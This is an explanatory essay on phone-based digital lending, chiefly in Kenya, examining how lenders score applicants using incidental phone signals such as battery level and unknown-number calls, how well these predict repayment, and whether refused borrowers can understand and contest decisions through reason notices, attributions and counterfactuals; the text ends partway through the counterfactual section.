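# Legibility and Contestability of AI Decisions Based on Incidental Behavior: The Case of Phone-Based Lending

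## How a phone's records become a lending decision

Digital credit is small-scale lending by phone. The customer applies on a phone, a computer program decides, and the money arrives on the same phone, usually without a loan officer taking part. Lenders in Kenya, Nigeria, India and other emerging markets make many of these loans to people about whom credit bureaus have little information. Some lenders therefore use records of how the applicant uses the phone, such as how full the battery usually is, when the applicant sends texts, and how many calls involve unknown numbers. This practice raises questions of legibility (whether a person who is refused can learn what the refusal was based on, understand it and use that knowledge) and contestability (whether the person can challenge the refusal on stated grounds and have someone review it and change it if it was wrong). It also raises a question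 of consent, since few people think about loan applications when they charge their phones.

Kenya has the most developed market of this kind in Africa. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), which draws on nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring startups and banks in Nairobi, cites World Bank survey figures that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers. A conventional credit score would be of little use for many of these people because it summarizes what earlier lenders reported to a credit bureau, and "thin-file" borrowers have too short a record for that. Young people and rural women make up much of this group in Kenya.

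Alternative data are any data other than bureau records that a lender uses to judge credit risk. Singhal and ElShazly (2026), in *Cracking the Credit Code*, mapped 448 firms for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, and found that transaction data (mobile money, digital wallets, bank statements) were the most common input. It is easy to see why a lender would look at money coming in and going out. Battery level, by contrast, is an incidental signal, meaning a trace of behavior that the person produced for reasons unrelated to credit and that has no evident link to repayment. Most of the hard questions about phone-based lending concern incidental signals, though these signals are a minority of what lenders use.

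### From application to refusal

When a new customer applies for a loan, the lender confirms who they are, collects whatever records it can reach, and turns them into features, the measured quantities that a scoring model takes as input, such as calls made per week. The same raw record can yield many features, such as last month's income, income two months ago, and income three months ago. The practitioners whom Mwesigwa and colleagues interviewed usually aimed for fewer than 20 features, and one dismissed firms' boasts of thousands as a "PR exercise."

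The lender then needs to know how much weight each feature deserves. For that it needs past borrowers, with their features as they stood when they applied and a label for each that records whether the loan came back. A common method, and the one a data scientist at a large Kenyan bank described, is logistic regression. If p is the probability that a borrower repays and x₁ to xₙ are the features, the model is

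log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

and the software picks the weights b that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The bank's team first sorts each feature into bins, or ranges, so that each range gets a weight of its own. Lenders often stretch and shift the result onto a friendlier scale, on which a fixed number of points always doubles the estimated odds of repayment. The number that comes out is the applicant's score. Nothing in the procedure requires a reason why a feature goes together with repayment. It is enough that it did so among past borrowers.

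A new lender has no past borrowers, so it typically starts with an expert scorecard, in which experienced credit staff assign points by judgment. A consultant who had worked on scoring at a large Kenyan bank told the ethnographers that "it's guesswork, but expert guesswork." The guesses can be badly wrong. One startup, called Moonshot in the study (a pseudonym), built its first model from little more than the total and variability of the money passing through an applicant's accounts over six months, and lent KES 500 (about four US dollars) at a time. Only about 20% of the loans were repaid. The team had assumed that people who handled large sums would repay a tiny one, but those customers did not much mind small penalties, often owed money to five or six lenders at once, and repaid when they felt like it. Moonshot responded in part with surveys and focus groups on borrowers' psychology. But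 the episode also supports choosing features from repayment data rather than intuition, and a lender that does so may end up relying on things no loan officer would have thought to ask about.

The training data includes repayment outcomes only for people who received a loan. Later lending does not fully close this gap, because a lender does not find out whether the people it turns away would have repaid. The data used to train the next model therefore does not show which refusals were mistakes.

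Practitioners distinguish application models, which score new customers, from behavioral models, which score existing customers partly on how they handled earlier loans. Lenders have the least information about new customers, and several banks in the study relied heavily on credit bureau scores to assess them, despite complaints about the scores' quality and coverage. A data scientist at one large bank described a final score made up of 85% bureau score and 15% internal score. Bureaus have almost no data on borrowers with thin credit files.

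The lender turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off, below which it refuses the loan. Singhal and ElShazly report, for example, that the lender Eshandi in Zambia automatically approves very small loans when a machine-learned score from mobile-money data is above 0.9. The cut-off is a business choice about how many defaults the lender will accept in return for more customers. If the lender changes the cut-off, an applicant with the same score can pass one month and fail the next.

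Many lenders also limit how much each person may borrow, and some use this limit instead of simply approving or refusing a loan. Moonshot's staff described two applicants who could each afford KES 20,000, but one had past usage data that called for caution. That person would start with a smaller limit and might work up to the full amount. The interviewee insisted that this was not a penalty. But a borrower who asks for KES 20,000 and gets 2,000 has been denied most of the loan without receiving a refusal they could ask about.

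### Where the records come from

The oldest method of phone-based lending in Kenya uses the telephone company's records. Safaricom, the dominant operator, launched the money-transfer service M-Pesa in 2007. In 2012 it joined with Commercial Bank of Africa (now NCBA) to launch M-Shwari, a savings and loan product that offered unsecured loans of KES 100 to KES 50,000. Its scorecard combined call detail records, which list the numbers, times and lengths of calls, with patterns in how customers bought airtime, or prepaid calling credit. The state's population register and, from 2013, compulsory SIM card registration helped link phone numbers to people. A telephone company already keeps call and airtime records for billing, so the applicant does not have to install anything.

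Safaricom also holds the history of payments through M-Pesa, which is much closer to what a lender wants to know. Competitors have had trouble getting access to it. The company has about 50 million subscribers in a country of 56 million, and at a 2025 industry workshop on data sharing, participants repeatedly named its monopoly as the obstacle. Representatives of phone companies and banks argued against handing over data they had spent a lot to acquire.

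Apps offered a way around this. The Silicon Valley startups Tala and Branch arrived in 2014 and 2015, and ran their own scoring models outside the systems of the banks and telephone companies. M-Pesa texts the customer after every transaction, and banks send similar alerts, so an app with permission to read the inbox can rebuild an approximate account statement. Many of the practitioners Mwesigwa and colleagues met regarded these messages as the best source available. Banks also use them, through partnerships with technology firms, though a product lead at one of them conceded that the result is "not 100% accurate."

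A well-funded Silicon Valley startup that wanted to enter the Kenyan market gave a local contractor 50,000 text messages to label for names, times, amounts and utility payments. The contractor's team suggested adding food and sports betting, which would extend a reconstructed bank statement into a record of personal habits. The chief executive of another startup said that its customer profiles covered whether people gamble and where they eat, and thought the same data might one day be useful in healthcare.

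The fourth source is metadata collected on the handset. Singhal and ElShazly list call and text metadata (who was contacted and when, not what was said), app usage, operating system and location. Lenders and their suppliers gather such data through a software kit, a ready-made block of code that a developer builds into an app. Moonshot had collected more than 500 million data points from users' devices this way, and in 2025 it launched a score that combined bureau data with text logs and phone metadata. Handset metadata also includes signals such as battery level, which no bank or telephone company would have in its own records.

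All four routes depend on the phone number belonging to the right person, but operators reissue numbers after a period of disuse. A former engineering manager at a large telephone company described a number that has had six or seven holders, most of whom had taken digital loans, and said that lenders often fail to track changes of holder. A new holder could inherit a stranger's history without knowing it exists.

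### Kenya's lenders since licensing

App lenders operated with little supervision for some years. Public complaints about high costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information then led to a licensing regime, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). The bank began receiving applications in March 2022, and the earliest licenses in its *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) date from September 19 of that year.

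By October 1, 2026, the central bank had licensed 281 digital lenders out of more than 900 applicants, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The article also reports the bank's August figures of 9.6 million loans worth KES 165.1 billion. Ngugi (2026), in *CBK Licenses 29 New Digital Lenders, Bringing Total to 281*, calculates an average of about KES 17,200 per loan, or roughly 130 US dollars.

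The central bank's totals for loans "granted" or "issued" are probably snapshots of what borrowers owed at the time, not running totals since 2022. *CBK licenses 27 more Digital Credit Providers, raising total to 153* (Odeny, 2025) gave a total of KES 76.8 billion for June 2025. *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported KES 153.8 billion in outstanding loans for June 2026, double the year before. Half of that is KES 76.9 billion, so the two reports almost certainly draw on the same series. If so, lenders make a good deal more than 9.6 million lending decisions a year, because many of these loans last only weeks and the total excludes refusals.

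It is harder to know how many of the decisions rest on phone behavior. Kevin Mutiso, chair of the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, wrote of the central bank's earlier total of 8.37 million loans in allAfrica's *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026): "No credit officer read 8.37 million applications. Models did." The first claim is easy to believe at KES 17,200 a loan, but the second depends on what counts as a model. Singhal and ElShazly found that fully autonomous scoring was still rare worldwide and that many providers used fixed rules, alone or combined with some machine learning. The licensed firms also include the microfinance organizations BRAC and ASA International as well as app lenders. Many loans go out over USSD, the menus that customers reach by dialing a short code on any phone, which give the lender no access to the files on the handset.

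The licensed lenders are also only part of the market. KCB Group, a bank, paid out KES 544 billion in mobile loans across the region in 2025, according to Pulse Kenya's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day*. That is the total lent over a year, so it is not directly comparable with the amount outstanding at the licensed firms. The government's own digital lender, the Hustler Fund, started in November 2022 with loans from KES 500. It had reached 28 million borrowers by July 2026, according to Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026). Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a figure of more than 68% for the share of its lending that was non-performing.

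### An invented scorecard

The following example, including its scoring rule and numbers, is invented to show what a refused borrower faces. A vegetable seller with little credit history applies for a first loan from a lender that requires at least 600 points. Every applicant starts with 420 points, and four features determine the rest of the score.

| Feature | Points | Vegetable seller | Average applicant |
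|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 420 | 420 |
| Average battery level | +1 per percentage point | 45%: +45 | 65%: +65 |
| Outgoing calls a week | +2 per call | 30: +60 | 35: +70 |
| Calls a week with a number not in the contacts | −3 per call | 15: −45 | 8: −24 |
| Days in the month with more than KES 500 in mobile money | +4 per day | 20: +80 | 18: +72 |
| **Score** | | **560** | **603** |

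The seller falls 40 points short of the cut-off and is refused. The average applicant clears it by three points. A real scorecard would probably have more features, sort them into bins, and add credit bureau data where available. This one is about as simple as a scoring rule can be, because if a person cannot understand or challenge a refusal based on five lines of arithmetic, a more complicated model will not make it easier.

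A lender could get mobile-money days from the telephone company or from texts in the phone's inbox, and outgoing calls from the telephone company or the phone's call log. The other two features, battery level and the count of calls with unknown numbers, require an app on the phone. The telephone company can't count calls with unknown numbers because that requires matching the call log against the contact list, which it does not have.

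The seller does better than the average applicant on the one feature clearly connected to money. The shortfall comes from the other three. Someone who works all day at a market stall far from a socket and takes calls from new customers would have a low battery reading and a high count of unknown numbers. They would get the same points as anyone else with those readings, whatever the cause.

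## Incidental signals and how well they predict repayment

The vegetable seller in the invented scorecard scored below the average applicant mainly on battery level and calls with unknown numbers. Both are incidental signals: people produce them for reasons unrelated to credit, they have no evident link to repayment though they may correlate with it among past borrowers, and someone told that a loan was refused because of one would not recognize it as a reason.

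### What counts as incidental

Most of what lenders ask about lacks at least one of these marks. Repayment history lacks all of them, since people build it up by borrowing and expect a past default to count against them. Applicants declare their income in order to get the loan. Mobile-money balances are harder to classify, because people keep money on their phones to pay for things, not to impress a lender. But a balance shows whether somebody could pay an installment, so it is an ordinary basis for a lending decision.

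Some lenders give applicants without credit records psychometric tests, which are questionnaires about attitudes and abilities. These can contain questions that seem unrelated to loans, but applicants know the lender will score their answers, and the designers intend the tests to measure ability and willingness to repay. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, note that such tests cost more because they require extra contact with each applicant. Phone records take none of the applicant's time, which is much of their appeal to lenders but also means applicants may never notice that they are being used.

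An evident link between a signal and repayment should be one that people can see before they look at the repayment data. Battery level does not have one, so it looks like the clearest case of an incidental signal. One could object that careful people both charge their phones and repay their loans. But if the data had shown the opposite, somebody would have explained that people with full batteries are out of work and spend all day near a socket. Shen (2022), in *Leverage Mobile Data in Consumer Credit Risk Modeling*, a thesis on phone installment plans in China, explains a similar signal in this way. Shen takes a long stretch offline as a bad sign because a responsible customer would not let work contacts lapse. That is plausible, but it is just as plausible that the person has an old phone or no electricity at home.

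Shared phones are harder to classify. Moonshot, the pseudonymous Nairobi startup, gives each handset an identifier and checks how many people have applied from it. Its data lead told Mwesigwa and colleagues that 20 applications in ten days under four phone numbers would be "weird," and most people would accept that as a reason to suspect fraud. But two sisters and their mother who share one handset would also raise the count, and sharing is common in rural areas and among low earners in cities, whom these lenders say they want to reach. So the count can be a recognizable ground for refusal at 20 and an incidental signal at three.

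Whether a signal is incidental depends on the feature a lender computes, not on the record it comes from. Singhal and ElShazly note that the frequency of airtime top-ups can reflect both steady habits and disposable income. From one list of top-ups, a lender can compute last month's total, which is a rough measure of spending power, and the share bought after ten at night, which is incidental. Similarly, the amounts in texts that record M-Pesa payments are equivalent to a bank statement, but the hours at which the texts arrive are incidental. Call logs can also yield features that are not incidental. Shen counted calls to numbers starting with 95, which Chinese banks and insurers use, and calls to alternative money lenders. Both counts bear on whether somebody already owes money, which any loan officer would want to know.

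The Mexican card issuer Vexi counts how often applicants press backspace while typing in their income. This behavior has some connection to credit because it happens during a credit application, but applicants don't correct typing errors to tell the lender something. It seems right to call this signal incidental as well, and to read the condition about the person's reasons as being about what they meant the lender to see.

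### How data teams find their signals

The Nairobi ethnography shows how practitioners choose signals. They typically start from a hunch about behavior, compute a feature, and keep it if it correlates with repayment and does not duplicate another feature. One of Moonshot's staff spent four hours reading transactions by hand to learn how people earned money, whether they bet and whether they saved. Another practitioner called feature selection a set of "cool tricks" that depended on checks nobody could automate.

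The teams' hunches about which behaviors predict repayment were often wrong. Several teams had assumed that saving money was a good sign and sports betting a bad one, but found cases where neither was true. They treated what they learned as a trade secret. Moonshot told the ethnographers that one feature let it account for betting without marking every bettor down, and asked them not to reveal what the feature was. A refused applicant is unlikely to learn more than the ethnographers did.

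Teams also look for data outside their own apps. Moonshot and its peers can draw records from other companies' banking and finance apps through the software kits those apps contain. Practitioners described pressure to make deals with government agencies for farm or satellite data and with betting companies for transaction data. Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that firms will process any record they can collect and classify, and their material supports this.

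Features that start from sensible hunches can still be hard to make sense of. Björkegren and Grissen built features that they thought had some intuitive link to repayment, such as a monthly rhythm in phone use, which might indicate a salary. They did this partly because correlations found by brute force tend to break down later and partly because lenders distrust black boxes. But they ended up with about 5,500 features, and one that ranked high in their more cautious model was the correlation between a person's daily number of outgoing texts and daily minutes of outgoing calls. It may capture something real about how a person organizes the day, but no borrower would recognize it. Goodier, a journalist writing for the news site ImpactAlpha about an IBM algorithm that used 100 phone data points, observed that data analysts "don't always know why such data points would matter."

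### How accurate the signals are

Studies of credit scores mostly report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose a lender tries every possible cut-off on borrowers whose outcomes it knows. At each one, some share of the defaulters fall below the line, and so do some share of the people who repaid. Plotting the one share against the other gives a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. It has a simple meaning: if you pick one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the better score to the one who repaid. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Kenyan lenders tend to quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is the same information on another scale:

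Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank considered a Gini of 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) decent for new applicants and a Gini of 0.6 (an AUC of 0.80) good for existing customers.

Björkegren and Grissen provide the cleanest test of call records. A telephone company in a middle-income South American country moved 7,068 prepaid customers to monthly billing, which gave each about 30 dollars of credit a month. Customers who were more than 15 days late counted as defaulters, and 11% defaulted. To learn about risk, the company picked customers from across the range of credit histories, including people with none. This largely avoids the usual problem that lenders see outcomes only for people they already thought were safe, although the company chose people who used their phones a good deal. The researchers had records of calls and texts, including their times, durations, locations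 and other parties, typically for 16 weeks before the switch. They had no data on top-ups or mobile money.

They tested the models on customers held out from the same period, and then trained them on earlier customers and tested them on later ones. These are the AUCs for the main models:

| Data and method | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records, logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.55 |
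| Call records, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Call records, random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Call records, random forest comparing only customers who switched in the same week | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The drop from 0.76 to 0.60 is the most instructive result. Repayment varied with the week in which customers switched, and detailed phone features can reflect both the events of that week and a customer's own traits. Comparing customers only within the same week removes most of this effect and leaves an AUC of roughly 0.6 to 0.64. That is better than the thin bureau records in that country and about what the Kenyan data scientist expected of a model for new applicants.

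About 12% of customers with bureau records defaulted. If the company had lent only to the half that the more cautious phone model rated safest, 8.3% of those borrowers would have defaulted, compared with 9.7% for the safest half by bureau score. That is a real gain for a lender. But these rates imply that about 16% of the refused half would have defaulted, so about five in six of the people refused would have repaid.

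The best-known study of website data, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), analyzed 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped first and sent an invoice afterward. It counted a purchase as a default if the shop handed the debt to a collection agency, which happened about 1% of the time. To predict default, it used ten facts that any website can log, such as the type of device, the email provider, the hour, and whether the customer mistyped their email address. The default rate was 2.14% for customers on phones, 0.74% for those on desktop computers, 1.97% for purchases between midnight and six in the morning, and 5.09% for the few customers who mistyped their email address.

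These ten facts together had an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for the credit bureau's score, and combining the two raised it to 0.736. The model did almost as well for customers who had no bureau score (0.683 when tested on customers it had not seen, against 0.688 for the rest). The working paper described the footprint as equaling or exceeding the bureau score, while the published article, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), claims only that it matches it. The shop had already turned away customers whose predicted chance of default was above 10%, so the model's performance on them is unknown. People buying furniture from a German shop also differ greatly from thin-file borrowers in Nairobi, and the researchers warn against applying the result to emerging markets.

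Shen reports higher AUCs, of 0.76 to 0.78, on about 90,000 Chinese customers who bought phones in installments over 24 months. But the models also used employment status, salary level and billing data, so these figures do not isolate what incidental signals contribute. None of these studies measured battery level. The evidence suggests that traces of phone use carry some information about repayment. A lender who wants to use battery level would still have to show that it improves the prediction.

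Singhal and ElShazly's analysis of the Zambian lender Eshandi covers more than a million loan applications from 2024, but they say that their report does not evaluate model performance. The Eshandi figures concern scores, approvals and loan sizes. Customers with higher scores got more repeat loans, which is largely to be expected when the lender grants loans by score. Women scored higher than men by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.0012 among rural borrowers. With several hundred thousand borrowers, such a gap is statistically significant, but it is too small to show much about who is more likely to repay.

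According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, *Effective credit scoring using limited mobile phone data* (Shema, 2019) found that airtime top-ups alone predicted repayment about as well as far more intrusive data at a leading telephone company in Rwanda. Shen describes the study as comparing a model that used only airtime data, a model that added past loans, and the lender's existing model. The loans were for airtime, so airtime records may have predicted their repayment especially well. Even so, given this result, lenders who want contact lists and location histories should have to show that the smaller set of data is not enough.

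A scorecard that ranks borrowers accurately may not keep defaults low in practice. A bank product lead told the ethnographers of scorecards with Ginis of 0.80 to 0.85 whose loans still defaulted at rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues expect such Ginis to bring defaults down to 3% to 6%. That estimate doesn't follow from the Gini alone, which measures only how well a model ranks people. Default rates also depend on how risky the applicants were and where the lender set the cut-off. Still, a ranking that good should have allowed the lender to do better, and the product lead suspected that the data behind the scores were inadequate.

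### The argument from predictive power

Supporters of these signals seldom set out their reasoning in full. It seems to go like this:

1. A lender may refuse people who are too unlikely to repay.
2. A lender may use any evidence that makes its estimate of that likelihood more accurate, wherever the evidence comes from.
3. Incidental signals make the estimate more accurate.
4. So a lender may refuse people because of incidental signals.

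Most people accept that lenders may turn away bad risks. Other borrowers end up paying for defaults, and a loan doesn't help someone who can't repay it.

Whether incidental signals make the estimate more accurate depends on what other data the lender has. They predicted repayment better than thin credit-bureau files in South America and about as well as a good bureau score in Germany. Neither study compared them with mobile-money records, which are the natural comparison in Kenya because many borrowers with thin files have them. If those records already contain most of the useful information, adding the battery level may improve the estimate very little.

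The argument depends mostly on the claim that any accurate evidence is acceptable, whatever its source, and as stated that claim is false. Sex or religion might predict repayment in some market, but American law forbids lenders to use them. Björkegren and Grissen thought that the identity of a person's contacts might be predictive, but left it out because they were hesitant to let a person's loan prospects depend on who their friends are. So even researchers who want phone data to succeed accept that some predictive evidence is off limits.

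The supporter can make a weaker and much more reasonable claim, that a lender may use accurate evidence unless there is a particular reason against it. Conventional scoring gives this claim some support, because it also uses more than past repayment. About 15% of a typical FICO score, the standard American credit score, depends on the length of a person's credit history, and a 20-year-old cannot avoid having a short one. Berg and colleagues note that the German bureau may draw on age, sex and past addresses. Anyone who objects to battery level on principle should probably object to some of this too. But a supporter who makes the weaker claim gives up the main point, since predictive power then creates only a presumption in favor of a signal and one has to look at the reasons against it.

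### Poverty, sex and occupation

One reason not to use a signal is that it may be a proxy for something else. Berg and colleagues attribute the gap in defaults between Android and Apple users to income, and cite research in which owning an Apple device was among the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. Lenders have good reason to consider income, but the device is a crude measure of it and counts against a solvent person with a cheap phone. Mobile-money records would measure income better and let the applicant point to an error.

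Björkegren and Grissen looked for weekly and monthly patterns in phone use because salaried workers may be paid monthly and vendors on market days, so these signals reflect occupation by design. A model that gives higher scores for monthly patterns favors salaried workers, regardless of how reliably an individual vendor repays.

The evidence on sex is more mixed. Singhal and ElShazly warn that women who share phones or use fewer smartphone features can get lower scores despite being good risks, and that leaving sex out of the model does not prevent this. At Vexi, women typed more deliberately than men, which was associated with better repayment. Björkegren and Grissen found that their models were about as accurate for women as for men, with wide margins of error. But an AUC computed among women measures only how well the model ranks women against each other, so it can equal the men's figure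 even when the lender's single cut-off refuses far more women than men. To detect this, a lender has to record applicants' sex and compare approval rates. One firm told Singhal and ElShazly that it had not yet done a formal check of this kind.

The other main reason for caution is that the signals change their meaning. In Germany in 2015 and 2016, customers with Yahoo addresses defaulted about twice as often as the average customer, and Berg and colleagues describe Yahoo as a mostly outdated service. Somebody who opened a Yahoo account when it was fashionable has done nothing since, but what the address suggests about its owner has changed. Meanings also vary by place. Mwesigwa and colleagues mention a phone-based loan product in one East African country whose developers used data from another, because the first had no suitable records. Lenders try to keep up by refitting their models, and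 one large Kenyan bank does so every month for its models of existing customers. This helps the lender's accuracy. For a borrower it means that the habit that sank one application may not matter to the next. (Meanings also shift when borrowers learn which habits count and change them on purpose.)

### Thin-file borrowers and the alternative of no loan

The reply to all these objections is that a lender who gives up incidental signals will stop lending to thin-file borrowers rather than treat them more fairly. The South American study gives this some support. It included 1,025 customers with no bureau record, so a bureau score could not be used to assess them. If the company had accepted only those whose phone records put them among the safer half of customers, 6.6% of those accepted would have defaulted, a lower rate than among the accepted customers with credit histories.

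Access to such loans also seems to help people. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, cite research on M-Shwari, a Kenyan phone-loan product. The research found that about a third of eligible people took it up, and that the loans made them about six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a financial setback.

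But the reply works only if the alternative to incidental signals is nothing, and lenders have other options. Shema's result suggests that a lender could use airtime data alone. Where few people default, it may not need a score. McSharry (2020) analyzed more than three million airtime loans and found that when the default rate is below 2%, a lender does better to lend to everyone. A lender can also start with a tiny loan and see whether the customer repays. The bank product lead said that the 80% or so of new customers who repay tend to go on repaying, and that some lenders lend to established good customers "without any scorecard." After one or two loans, a thin-file borrower has a repayment record with that lender, so there seems to be little reason for the lender to keep using battery level.

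Lending with little information is expensive. Moonshot's first loans of KES 500 mostly went unpaid. The government's Hustler Fund ignored betting and account turnover when scoring borrowers and did worse than the industry, though it also declined to report defaulters to the credit bureaus, which may have mattered more. Borrowers who do repay often cover these losses. So the reply is strong for a sizeable first loan to a person with no payment records, and much weaker for anybody else.

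The people in that position may also receive the decisions that are hardest to explain. Kanziga and colleagues built a model that adds a correction from hundreds of small decision trees to a readable scorecard, and measured how much of each prediction came from the scorecard. They used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, which did not record defaults, so the model predicted who had a bank account instead. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction that depended heavily on the opaque correction, and people with primary schooling or less were 32 points more likely than those with more. The measure itself may produce part of these gaps, since it tends to class predictions as opaque when the predicted chance of having an account is low. The correction raised the AUC by only 0.015 over a plain scorecard.

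## What a refused borrower can be told and can understand

The lender in the invented example could show the vegetable seller the whole scorecard and the sum that came to 560. The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research group within the nonprofit Accion, found that some real digital borrowers in Rwanda received only a line such as "Your credit limit is zero." A lender has many options between these two messages, some more legible than others.

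### Four questions about a refusal

It helps to split legibility into four questions, because an explanation can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Disclosure: has the lender told the applicant what the refusal rested on?
2. Comprehension: can the applicant follow it?
3. Reason: does it count as a reason to refuse somebody a loan?
4. Use: can the applicant do anything with it, such as correct a mistake, answer it, or apply again with a better chance?

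"You still owe another lender KES 2,000" does well on all four criteria. "Your credit limit is zero" fails on disclosure because it only restates the refusal as a number. An income too low for the loan is clearly a reason for refusal, but being told so may be of little use to a person who can't earn more.

Suppose the lender writes to the seller, "Your battery was often low." This is a true reason for the refusal, and anyone who owns a phone can understand it. The seller can even act on it by buying a power bank. But the seller would naturally ask what a low battery has to do with the loan, and the lender could answer only that borrowers with low batteries defaulted more often in the past.

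A lender that published default rates for people with full and empty batteries would be doing better than one that sent a bare list of factors, but the seller would still have no effective reply. The seller has less reason to accept the refusal than a patient has to accept treatment based on a blood marker whose connection to the disease nobody has worked out, because the patient can ask for a second test and the doctor is acting for the patient's benefit. Somebody accused of leaving a debt unpaid can reply that they paid it, or that the debt belongs to a previous holder of the phone number. The seller could reply that the market stall has no socket, but that would only rebut a claim that low batteries show carelessness. The lender has claimed only that low batteries correlate with default, which the seller's explanation doesn't disprove.

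So the battery message may fail as a reason even though it is clear and true. But if the lender had good evidence about why low batteries are associated with default, it would have an explanation the seller could dispute.

### Secrecy, technical knowledge and the model itself

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Firms keep their methods secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read the code or mathematics, and some models are hard for anyone to follow because they combine many inputs in ways that don't match how people reason. Disclosure rules can address secrecy, and teaching and plain language can address missing knowledge, but only a different model or some way of summarizing the existing one can address the complexity of the model itself.

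Mwesigwa and colleagues describe firms in Nairobi that wanted to know what competitors were doing but kept their own work under nondisclosure agreements. When Moonshot launched its new score, its technology chief told the audience that it was 80% better than rival scores at telling good borrowers from bad, but did not name the rivals. One startup did give the researchers an anonymized dataset with more than 80,000 rows and more than 260 features, so firms can disclose a good deal when they choose the recipient. They have a reason to withhold such information from applicants, who might use it to game the score.

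Sometimes the lender itself would struggle to explain a refusal. A former employee of a large telephone company told the ethnographers that Safaricom had "no one source of truth" for customer data, and that staff pulled records from several internal databases. One large bank ran at least 25 scoring models and Moonshot at least 15, most of them for different loan products. To explain a refusal, the lender has to know which version of which model produced it, and from which records. A lender can solve this record-keeping problem by storing the inputs and the score with every decision.

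The model's opacity is also partly a choice. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, has said it adopted simpler regression models because they are easier to explain and perform about as well. Simpler models do not always perform as well. Kanziga and colleagues cite a benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. On a standard set of Taiwanese credit data, their own hybrid of a scorecard and an opaque correction beat the plain scorecard by 0.057. The gain on the East African survey data was about a quarter of that, so a lender there should have to show what an opaque model adds before using one.

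The invented scorecard has none of these kinds of opacity once the lender publishes it, since anyone who can add can check it. But the seller would still not know why a loan should depend on a phone battery. Incidental signals therefore create a separate problem that a simple, public model does not remove.

### Reason notices and attributions

The oldest kind of explanation is the reason notice, a short statement of the main factors behind a refusal. American law has long required lenders to provide one. To write a notice from a scorecard, the lender compares the applicant's points on each feature with a standard, ranks the features by how far the applicant falls short, and describes the top few in stock phrases. The seller's notice might list a high number of calls with unknown numbers, a low battery level and few outgoing calls.

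An attribution goes further and gives the amounts. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features. For a model that simply adds up points, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − rⱼ)

where bⱼ is the points per unit, xⱼ is the applicant's value and rⱼ is the reference value, here that of the average applicant. The seller had 15 calls a week with unknown numbers against an average of eight, at −3 points each, so the share is −3 × 7 = −21. The battery gives 1 × (45 − 65) = −20, outgoing calls give 2 × (30 − 35) = −10, and days with more than KES 500 in mobile money give 4 × (20 − 18) = +8. The shares add up to −43, exactly the gap between the seller's 560 and the average applicant's 603.

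The choice of reference matters a great deal. The lender could instead count the points the applicant loses on each feature compared with its best possible value, such as a battery that is always full. The table shows both methods and the change in each feature that would by itself bring the seller's score to the cut-off of 600.

| Feature | Seller's value | Points against the average applicant | Points against the best possible value | Change that alone reaches 600 |
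|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a week with a number not in the contacts | 15 | −21 | −45 | 14 fewer, leaving 1 |
| Average battery level | 45% | −20 | −55 | up to 85% |
| Outgoing calls a week | 30 | −10 | no maximum | 20 more, making 50 |
| Days in the month with more than KES 500 | 20 | +8 | −40 | 10 more, making 30 |

When the seller's values are compared with the average, calls with unknown numbers are the main factor and the mobile-money record counts in the seller's favor. When they are compared with the best possible values, the battery is the main factor and the mobile-money record becomes one of the main reasons for refusal. Both columns are calculated correctly. A lender that preferred not to mention batteries could therefore send a notice citing too few days with money in the account, and the notice would be both plausible and true. An applicant learns little from the "main factors"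 without also knowing which comparison the lender used.

A plain reason notice also leaves out how much each factor counted, so the seller can't see that the top two are practically tied or how much would have to change. Bringing calls with unknown numbers down to the average of eight gives a score of only 581, while bringing all three weak features to the average gives 611.

People can use an explanation to look for mistakes as well as for advice. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment that tested this by comparing several kinds of explanation. Participants judged credit decisions, and the three errors they might catch were wrong input data, too much reliance on one feature, and a relevant feature that the model ignored. The experiment separately measured whether people understood the explanation, for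 example whether they knew which way a feature had pushed the decision.

The seller needs different information to catch each of these errors. To catch a wrong input, the seller needs the recorded value, 15 calls, which the figure of −21 does not show. To see that the lender relies heavily on two odd features, the seller needs the attribution. To notice that the lender ignored years of rent paid on time for the stall, the seller needs the complete list of features, because an account of the four the lender did use does not show what it left out.

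Errors in incidental signals are particularly hard for borrowers to catch. The seller can check the number of days with more than KES 500 against M-Pesa messages. But hardly anyone knows their average battery level over the past month, so a person told that it was 45% cannot check the figure and will probably believe it.

### Counterfactuals and the advice they give

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with a battery average of 85%, you would have had the loan." The idea appeals because the lender can give the applicant a definite answer without disclosing the model. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on European explanation law, credits a 2018 law journal article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell with making the idea popular.

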